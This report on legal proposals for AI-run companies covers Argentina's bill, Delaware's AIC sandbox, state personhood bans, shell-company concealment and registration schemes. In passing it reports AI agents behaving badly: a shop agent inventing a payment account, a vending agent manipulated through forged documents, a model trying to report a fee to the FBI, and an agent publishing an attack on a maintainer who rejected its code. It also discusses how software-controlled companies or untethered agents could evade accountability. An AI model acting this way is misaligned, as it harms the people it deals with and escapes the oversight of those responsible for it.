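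The Senate took up the bill in late June, according to Perfil's *El Senado debate la nueva ley que permitirá crear empresas sin humanos* (2026). Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, defended it before the Senate's General Legislation Committee. Muñoz's *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (2026) reports objections about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs. Congress had not passed the bill by 27 September, when experts quoted in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) called it an unprecedented leap into the void.

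Milei argues that a defined legal category would make AI-run businesses easier to regulate, because officials would have a named company to pursue instead of software. The historian Yuval Noah Harari replies that removing an accountable human creates the kind of gap in liability that company law exists to prevent. After Milei compared his plan to the Dutch East India Company, Harari pointed out that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire.

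The Dutch East India Company is a good warning about powerful companies, but human directors ran it, so it doesn't show that human control would prevent abuse. Harari's point about liability is stronger. A named company gives a court a defendant, but the company may have no money, and the threat of prison doesn't deter software. The bill's human promoter and representative partly address this problem, and they also make the corporation less "non-human" than its name suggests.

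Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI business, objected that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. The rights described in the bill, such as signing contracts and holding assets, would belong to the corporation, although some reports say the bill would give AI legal personality. In Perfil's *Ex titular de la Inspección General de Justicia* (2026), Daniel Vítolo, a former head of Argentina's company regulator, says that press coverage has exaggerated the bill and that AI is not yet a legal subject in the country. He would make it one in order to regulate it. In *Milei vs. Harari* (2026), the lawyer Fernando Tomeo warns against using innovation as an excuse to weaken principles that have worked for decades.

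### Delaware's proposed trial

Delaware's plan began with a legislative resolution. The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) then set up a subcommittee to design a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which companies can test something new under relaxed rules. The draft bill of 2 June 2026, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware House of Representatives, 2026), would create an "artificial intelligence company" (AIC) that could exist only inside the sandbox.

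| | Argentina's bill | Delaware's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | AI agents or robots | An AI agent |
| Owner | Human shareholders optional | One member, which must be a human being or a Delaware company, partnership or trust |
| Who pays if the company cannot | The promoter, for obligations at formation | The member, in some circumstances |
| Duration | Permanent | Up to 24 months for each test, in a 30-month programme |
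| Status | Before Congress in late September 2026 | Not yet introduced in November 2026 |

Delaware's draft would not allow the companies that Bayern describes. An AIC must dissolve if it has no member, and its operating agreement cannot change this. One AIC also cannot own another. If the AI agent stops working, the member must appoint a new one within 30 days and run the business until it does.

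The agent must document every action in a signed record, and the member must keep these records for at least two years after the trial. Because it is difficult to prove what software intended, the draft presumes that an AI agent knows whatever it can derive from its training and that it intended any consequence an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen.

A committee that includes the secretary of state, the attorney general and the chief justice would choose the participants. It could exempt them from particular state rules if the responsible agency agreed, but not from criminal or consumer-protection law. Participants could test an AIC only on other organisations, not individual consumers. Before each deal, the AIC would have to disclose that it was part of a temporary trial that the state did not endorse. An official could suspend the trial immediately and order the company to dissolve.

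An AIC could run most kinds of business, but not a bank. Spotlight Delaware, a local news site, asked the bill's main drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant. He conceded that it could but did not think a company would try.

### How much protection would the owner get?

Zeberkiewicz says the attraction for companies is a liability shield. Members of an ordinary LLC already have one, but an injured person might argue that an AI-run company was the owner's agent or tool. The draft rules out liability on that basis alone, provided the AIC was "adequately capitalized" when it acted. That means its assets must exceed its debts plus a minimum amount of capital set by the secretary of state, with at least that minimum held in cash or similar assets.

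The member would still be liable for using the company to commit fraud or a wilful violation of law. The draft defines "wilful" to include cases where the member should have known that the conduct was of a prohibited kind. The member would also be liable for letting the AIC do business that the member should have known was outside the company's stated purpose.

The law professor Ann Lipton questions whether an AIC would give its owner the intended protection, according to Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*. The draft's own rules on capital give one reason for doubt. Suppose the minimum is $100,000 and an AIC with $300,000 loses a lawsuit for $1 million:

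Assets needed: more than $1,000,000 + $100,000 = $1,100,000

Shortfall: more than $1,100,000 − $300,000 = $800,000

The draft requires the member to add whatever capital the AIC needs to stay adequately capitalised, and lets creditors enforce that duty. Read literally, this could make the member pay the $800,000. But under another section, a member is not liable for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" merely for being a member. A court would have to reconcile the two provisions, unless legislators did so first.

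Jenkins has the opposite worry. He asks why anyone would want to protect the owners of a dangerous AI from liability at all.

### The case for giving AI a legal form

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that a ban on AI-run companies would fail because the technology already exists and the business would move offshore or onto anonymous networks. They would rather give AI agents a legal form that makes their conduct traceable and gives injured parties somebody to sue. Nay and the law professor Daniel Gervais made a similar case in 2023, warning that without legal entities around AI agents, society would lose much of its ability to track what the agents do and prevent harm (quoted in Vanderbilt Law School's *With AI-Managed Corporations on the Horizon*).

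An article in Technical.ly adds that an AI-run LLC would have an incentive to obey the law because it would need insurance, which business partners usually demand. Insurers might insist on safeguards, but the incentive works only if the AI agent competently pursues the company's long-term interests.

The offshore argument also has a weakness, because the sandbox is voluntary and a company that wants to avoid scrutiny is unlikely to apply. The trial could produce useful evidence about how cooperative companies behave, but much less about the anonymous businesses that its supporters fear. It may also do little for bystanders injured by an AIC, who never dealt with it and so never received its disclosures.

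Both authors have an interest in the plan. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state and would help run the trial, while John Nay heads Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing the framework. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out this overlap. Delaware also earns more than $2 billion a year from company taxes and fees, about a third of its revenue. Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year, and Patibanda-Sanchez has said that a successful new type of company would be a "huge benefit" to the state's finances.

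The legislature is not due to consider the bill until 2027, and three-fifths of the members of each chamber would have to approve it because it contains a tax. On 26 October James Comer, the chair of the US House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, considers transparency an unresolved question. Under the draft, the public could not see the records that participants give the state, although the committee would have to publish a final report.

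### State laws against AI personhood

By contrast, Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. The laws also deny it to animals and parts of the natural environment, such as rivers in Utah's case, because legislators were partly responding to campaigns for the rights of nature.

A law that denies AI legal personhood would not necessarily stop an AI-run company. If software controls an LLC, the LLC is the legal person and the software needs no rights of its own. Arbel and colleagues propose a human-owned company for AI agents, which would avoid AI personhood in the same way.

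Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, goes further. It would declare AI systems non-sentient, prohibit them from owning property and bar them from serving as a company's director, officer or manager. It would also hold owners and developers responsible for harm their systems cause. Missouri legislators have proposed a similar bill. The ban on AI managers would do more to prevent AI-run companies than a ban on personhood, but a company formed in Delaware might argue that Ohio has no authority over its internal management.

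### Can AI actually run a business?

Legal permission would matter little if AI agents could not keep a business running. In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs tested whether an agent could do so with Project Vend, a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set prices, contacted suppliers and dealt with customers over a messaging service. It could search the web and keep notes. Andon Labs' staff did the physical work, such as restocking the fridge.

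The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to under $800 in about a month. The agent ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes at a loss, and gave employees a discount even though nearly all its customers were employees. It also invented an account for customers to pay into, and at one point said it would deliver products in person, wearing a blazer and tie.

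Anthropic and Andon Labs then upgraded the agent to newer models, gave it better software for tracking costs and customers, and added a second agent as its chief executive. They also opened shops in New York and London. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that the business had mostly stopped having loss-making weeks. Requiring the agent to check prices and delivery times before making an offer helped a lot. The chief executive agent helped less, because it approved most requests for lenient treatment.

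The improved agent still made legal mistakes. It was ready to agree to a contract to buy onions later at a fixed price until an employee pointed out that US law forbids trading in onion futures. It also offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. A human manager might make either mistake, but here people caught both before they did any damage.

Customers with time to experiment could also manipulate the agent. Andon Labs put a similar vending machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where reporters persuaded it to give away its stock and used forged company documents to override its chief executive. The machine lost more than $1,000. Anthropic's employees had also tried to trick their shop, so neither trial shows how an AI shopkeeper would do with ordinary customers.

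Andon Labs' simulations remove the human help but also the physical shop. In the original version of its Vending-Bench test, each model started with $500 and ran a simulated vending machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 over five runs, compared with $844 for one human player, but it lost money in its worst run. In another run, a model treated the machine's $2 daily fee as a crime and tried to report it to the FBI. A model can therefore have a good average even if some of the companies it ran would fail. These results also come from early models, so they are a poor guide to what current ones can do.

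The AI agent Luna runs a shop in San Francisco, but Andon Labs holds the lease and employs the staff. The trial shows that an AI can make consequential business decisions, such as whom to hire, but not that a company can operate without a human or a conventional company behind it.

People sometimes announce that an AI agent has set up its own company, but these are only claims unless records show who formed and owns the company. Patibanda-Sanchez told Delaware's AI Commission that an AI agent probably could not start an LLC there because of the "human touches" built into the process, Government Technology reports. Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a law clinic that explored whether an AI could manage or part-own a company under Wyoming law, but this was a legal hypothesis, not a record of a working business.

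A certificate of formation may not show whether a human is in charge of an LLC, since many states do not require it to name the members. But to get the federal tax number that a US company usually needs to open a bank account, the applicant must name a "responsible party", who must be a human unless the applicant is a government body.

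## Can AI be hidden behind a company?

A company can hide its use of AI fairly easily, because the law rarely requires it to say who or what makes its decisions. Most disclosure rules concern a company's owners. People can hide ownership too, but this becomes harder once the company needs a bank account, pays tax or has to defend itself in court.

### Four things a company can conceal

A company might hide that AI makes its decisions, which model its product uses, who uses the computing power it rents, or who owns the company.

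No company is publicly known to have hidden that AI agents ran it. In the closest cases, humans signed automated decisions. ProPublica, an American news organisation, reported in 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months after software flagged them. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. Cigna said that the software helped it pay for routine tests faster.

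Companies have launched AI products without disclosing which model they use. In March 2026 the maker of the coding tool Cursor launched its Composer 2 model without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A user spotted Kimi's name in a technical identifier, and the company confirmed that it had used the model. One of its founders said that leaving this out had been a mistake. Nothing suggests that the company broke the law, but a customer trying to avoid Chinese models could not have relied on the launch announcement.

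Evidence about hidden users of computing power is less complete. The best-known case involving rented chips is Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over its Chinese customers, but the suspicion is unproven. In November 2025, US prosecutors charged four people with illegally exporting Nvidia chips to China, in a case involving chips that were sold rather than rented. According to the indictment, they did this partly through a Florida company that had an estate agent's name but did no property business.

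Hidden ownership is by far the best documented form of concealment. Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, describe how officials in Bangkok searched a plane in 2009 and found North Korean weapons bound for Iran. A New Zealand shell company had leased the plane, and there was no information on who controlled the company. They also describe how the son of Equatorial Guinea's president used Californian shell companies to hold a $35 million mansion in Malibu.

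A company can be honest about its owner and still conceal its use of AI. Better ownership records would therefore help investigators find someone to hold responsible, but would not help them determine whether that person made the decisions.

### LoPucki's argument

LoPucki (2018) argues in *Algorithmic Entities* that company law would make dangerous AI more dangerous. Software on its own can steal data or demand a ransom, but it cannot own a building or sue a customer who doesn't pay. A company it controlled could do both. The company would also be a safer disguise than a false human identity, because it would really exist.

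Bayern, whose work on companies without members prompted the article, had responded to such fears by arguing that software could already do all this with one willing human collaborator. LoPucki answers that almost any human would refuse to do some things, and that courts can imprison humans. Software could also copy itself into a new company within hours. LoPucki therefore expects companies controlled only by software to do best in crime.

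One of the argument's four premises is that software may lawfully control most types of company. To test this, LoPucki formed a Delaware corporation whose founding document gave management to an LLC instead of a board of directors. Delaware requires directors to be human, but its statute lets a corporation's founding document change who manages the business. The state accepted the corporation and later accepted its annual report, which named no director.

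The experiment shows that Delaware's filing office did not object to the arrangement, but it does not show how a court would rule if the arrangement caused harm. Other countries are stricter. India requires directors to be human, and Britain requires every company to have at least one human director. A human director could still approve whatever an AI recommended, so these rules ensure somebody can be blamed but do not guarantee human judgement.

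LoPucki's next premise is that companies can change jurisdiction easily. A company can usually incorporate in one place and operate in another, and the law of the place where it is incorporated governs its internal affairs. If one state banned AI managers, a company could move its registration without moving its business. LoPucki surveyed eight jurisdictions and found that only China and Japan meaningfully restricted this.

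That is still broadly true, though EU law now requires national authorities to block a cross-border conversion meant for abusive or fraudulent purposes. But changing where a company is registered does not move its warehouses or customers. A company registered abroad must still follow local tax, consumer and criminal law wherever it operates, and a court can seize whatever it owns there.

### Can governments tell who controls a company?

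The third premise is that governments, especially in the United States, often cannot find out who controls the companies they create. In 2018 a bill requiring companies to name their beneficial owners had been before Congress for nearly a decade, and LoPucki cited an estimate that it had a 1% chance of passing.

Congress proved that estimate wrong by passing the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021. From January 2024, most small companies had to report their owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. But in March 2025 FinCEN exempted American companies. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* explains that a final rule made the exemption permanent on 14 August 2026. Some foreign companies that register to do business in the United States must still report, but only their foreign owners. FinCEN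 also said it would delete the information Americans had already provided.

LoPucki's premise was therefore becoming outdated in 2024 but is now largely correct again for American companies. An American who forms an LLC and leaves it to an AI agent does not have to report their ownership to FinCEN.

Other countries still require companies to report their owners. Britain has had a public register since 2016, but for years nobody checked the entries. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) found an entry for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". In November 2025 Britain began requiring directors and major owners to prove their identity. EU countries also keep registers, though the EU's highest court ended unrestricted public access in 2022 on privacy grounds. Authorities, banks, and journalists and others with a legitimate interest can still search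 them.

Governments designed all these registers to identify a human, because international standards do not let a company or an AI count as a beneficial owner. The owner of an AI-run company can therefore complete every form truthfully without mentioning AI.

A company that no human owned or controlled would have a harder choice, since it would have to either admit this or name a false owner. LoPucki thinks investigators could expose some false owners by questioning them, because people who lend their names to criminals usually confess when the police arrive.

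### Competition for incorporations

LoPucki's last premise is that governments compete to sell incorporations, so none can adopt strict rules without losing business to the others. This gives Delaware and other small jurisdictions a strong financial reason to keep company law permissive. LoPucki predicts that the competition will end in no meaningful regulation.

The history of ownership rules is evidence against such a strong prediction. Findley, Gullo and their co-authors compared laws on financial secrecy and money laundering in 61 jurisdictions from 1990 to 2015. Even the weakest laws in 2015 were stricter than most of the strongest in 1990. Offshore centres had often gone further than large, rich countries, mainly because those countries had pressured them. International pressure can therefore overcome competition, but the United States faced less pressure and has now abandoned most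 of its own reporting requirement.

The 2026 bills on AI-run companies are also mixed evidence. Argentina and Delaware both hope to attract business, but Delaware's draft would require an owner and detailed records. A state competing only on secrecy would have no reason to demand these.

### The shell-company experiment

Laws that are strict on paper may not work in practice. Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested this by posing as 21 invented consultants who wanted to buy shell companies. They sent 7,466 email enquiries to 3,773 company-formation agents in 182 countries. Each email said the customer wanted confidentiality and asked what identity documents the agent would need.

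Under the international standard, an agent should have asked for a certified copy of an official photo identity document, such as a passport. In 48% of replies, agents did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they did not ask for any. In the separate US sample, 41.5% of those who replied asked for no identification, compared with 16.5% in the international sample.

The researchers also varied the emails at random to see what made agents more careful. Telling agents about the international rules made no difference. Offering to pay extra for confidentiality made them less likely to ask for certified documents. Agents were less likely to reply to a customer who looked corrupt, but those who did reply were no stricter about identification.

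A second round in 2020 and 2021 found no improvement:

| Result, as a share of all enquiries | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Agent refused | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Agent asked for certified identification | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Agent asked for weaker identification | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Agent asked for no identification | 8.7% | 10% |

A customer would have needed about 11 enquiries to get an offer of an untraceable company in the first round and about 10 in the second. Findley and colleagues caution that the two rounds covered different groups of agents, so the small decline may not be real. Still, the results make it hard to argue that a decade of new rules had helped.

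The experiment shows that people could obtain anonymous companies by email. An AI agent can write the same emails, so this first step does not clearly require a human. But the researchers did not test whether an AI could complete the purchase and run a business, or count how many companies AI already controls. The second round also predates Britain's identity checks and today's AI agents.

An agent who is willing to form a company may not be willing to arrange a bank account for it. LoPucki describes an earlier, smaller test in which Sharman approached 54 agents. Seventeen were willing to form a company without independent proof of identity, but only two of those would also arrange an anonymous bank account.

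### What makes concealment difficult

A company that does business leaves records with banks, tax authorities and suppliers. Investigators can use these even if its registration is uninformative.

| Source of evidence | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bank identity checks | Human owners and a human manager | Whether the manager makes the decisions |
| Tax filings | A human answerable for the filing | Whether AI runs the business |
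| Audits | Who approves payments and contracts | Companies too small to need an audit |
| Court disclosure | Owners, messages and software logs | Disputes that never reach court |
| Compute bills | Heavy use of AI | Models running on the company's own hardware |

The checks that banks run on business customers have become more important in the United States since companies stopped reporting their owners to the government. A bank must identify anyone who owns at least 25% of the business. It must also identify one person with significant responsibility for managing it, so an AI-run company would have to name a human manager. If that person had no real role, the company would have given the bank false information.

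FinCEN has also relaxed these checks. Since February 2026, banks no longer have to identify a customer's owners again each time the customer opens another account, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). They must still identify the owners when the customer opens its first account, when new facts cast doubt on the earlier information, and when the bank's own risk procedures require it, according to TCM Bank's *FinCEN relaxes certain beneficial owner requirements* (2026). A bank may therefore be slow to learn that a company has changed hands.

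In November, FinCEN proposed writing this change into its rules. According to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence, Codify Beneficial Ownership Relief* (2026), the proposal also specifies what banks must find out about each owner and confirms that they may ask for more. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) says some of the changes concern immigration status. The proposal would not require a bank to ask whether AI runs the company.

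A lawsuit can reveal much more, because the other side can demand internal documents and question a human representative under oath. If a case is in a US federal court because the parties come from different states, an LLC must also identify its members and their citizenship. A company that refused to comply could lose the case.

Compute bills could provide a clue about who makes the decisions. Suppose a company runs 100 AI agents around the clock at $2 an hour each:

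100 × $2 × 8,760 hours ≈ $1.75 million a year

If a company had one employee and a large turnover, an auditor might reasonably ask what its AI agents did. Its bill from an AI provider would not prove that the agents managed the company, since a software firm might spend as much on using AI to write code. A company that ran an open-weight model on its own chips would have no such bill, though it would still have to buy hardware and electricity.

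Courts can also pierce the corporate veil. LoPucki notes that when one person controls several companies, a court has grounds to treat them as one. It is less clear what a court would do if several companies ran copies of the same software but shared no human owner.

### Ownership tests for chips and models

Some export rules and AI developers' terms depend on who owns a customer as well as where it is. The November 2026 chip rule depends on where a data centre's customers have their headquarters or ultimate parent company. US financial sanctions extend to any company that is at least half owned by sanctioned people or companies, taken together. Since September 2025, Anthropic's terms have barred companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from countries it does not serve, such as China.

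These tests depend on a company's nationality and who controls it, so they treat an AI-run company with a Chinese parent the same way as a human-run one. Suppliers apply the tests by checking company records and asking customers to certify who owns them, so the tests work better where ownership records are reliable. Anthropic's allegation that Moonshot and others used fraudulent accounts illustrates why a developer also needs to check who its customers are.

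### A registered company for AI agents

Arbel and colleagues propose a human-owned company for AI agents, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. Its owners would have to register their identities, which would make the link between an AI and its owner visible from the start.

Pearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* explains how an A-corp's digital certificate could work. The company would hold a secret key, a long number that it uses to sign documents electronically. The certificate would contain a matching public key, which anyone could use to check the signature. A landlord who received a signed lease could confirm which A-corp had agreed to it, and a court could look up the owners.

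The owners would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited powers to other agents. One agent might be allowed to order stock but not take out a loan. If an agent acted without the certificate, the law would not treat the action as the company's. The owners could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

Arbel and colleagues also want the law to influence the AI agents directly. Agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, so they would have a reason to avoid fines and to keep the certificate away from unreliable agents. A-corps that did this badly would lose their assets and fail. This argument depends on the agents planning ahead, and an agent with one short task might not care whether the company survived.

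Some AIs could stay hidden even with A-corps, because an owner could keep using an ordinary company or register somebody else as the owner. Arbel and colleagues consider voluntary adoption insufficient and discuss making A-corps compulsory. People who wanted to avoid responsibility would have little reason to volunteer, since registration would make them easier to sue. A legal requirement could give them a reason to register if banks, landlords and cloud companies had to refuse agents without a certificate.

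### Agents with nobody behind them

An A-corp needs a human owner, but some agents may not have one whom the law can find. Pearson calls an agent "untethered" if its actions cannot practically be traced to a person or organisation that the law can hold responsible. Someone might deliberately release an agent, or die while it is still running. The person responsible might live in a country such as North Korea, beyond the reach of other countries' courts. An agent might create other agents, which create more, until nobody can connect the last one to the first. Even if victims can trace an agent to a shell company, they may have no real defendant if the company has no assets and nobody meaningful behind it.

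An incident in February 2026 came close to this. An AI agent published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a widely used software library, after Shambaugh rejected code it had submitted. Nobody could publicly identify the agent's operator, who later came forward but remained anonymous. The harm was to one person's reputation, and the police might have identified the operator if the agent had committed a serious crime.

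Pearson explores whether such agents should have to hold money that a court could take. The threat would be limited to what an agent had, so an agent with $10,000 would lose no more for causing $10 million of damage than for causing $10,000. A higher requirement would provide more compensation, but could push agents towards countries or companies that did not impose it. An agent would also need to earn or borrow the money before it could register, so it might operate unregistered until then.

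Computing power may be a better point of control, because an agent cannot run without it. Pearson quotes the economist Shruti Rajagopalan, who compares an unregistered agent to a ship without a nationality, which the authorities may stop for that reason alone. Cloud companies could refuse to run unregistered agents. This would miss agents that use stolen credentials, or that run on private hardware or with providers that ignore the rule. Pearson accepts that registration would mainly catch agents already mostly law-abiding, but each provider that complied would make it more expensive for unregistered agents to operate.
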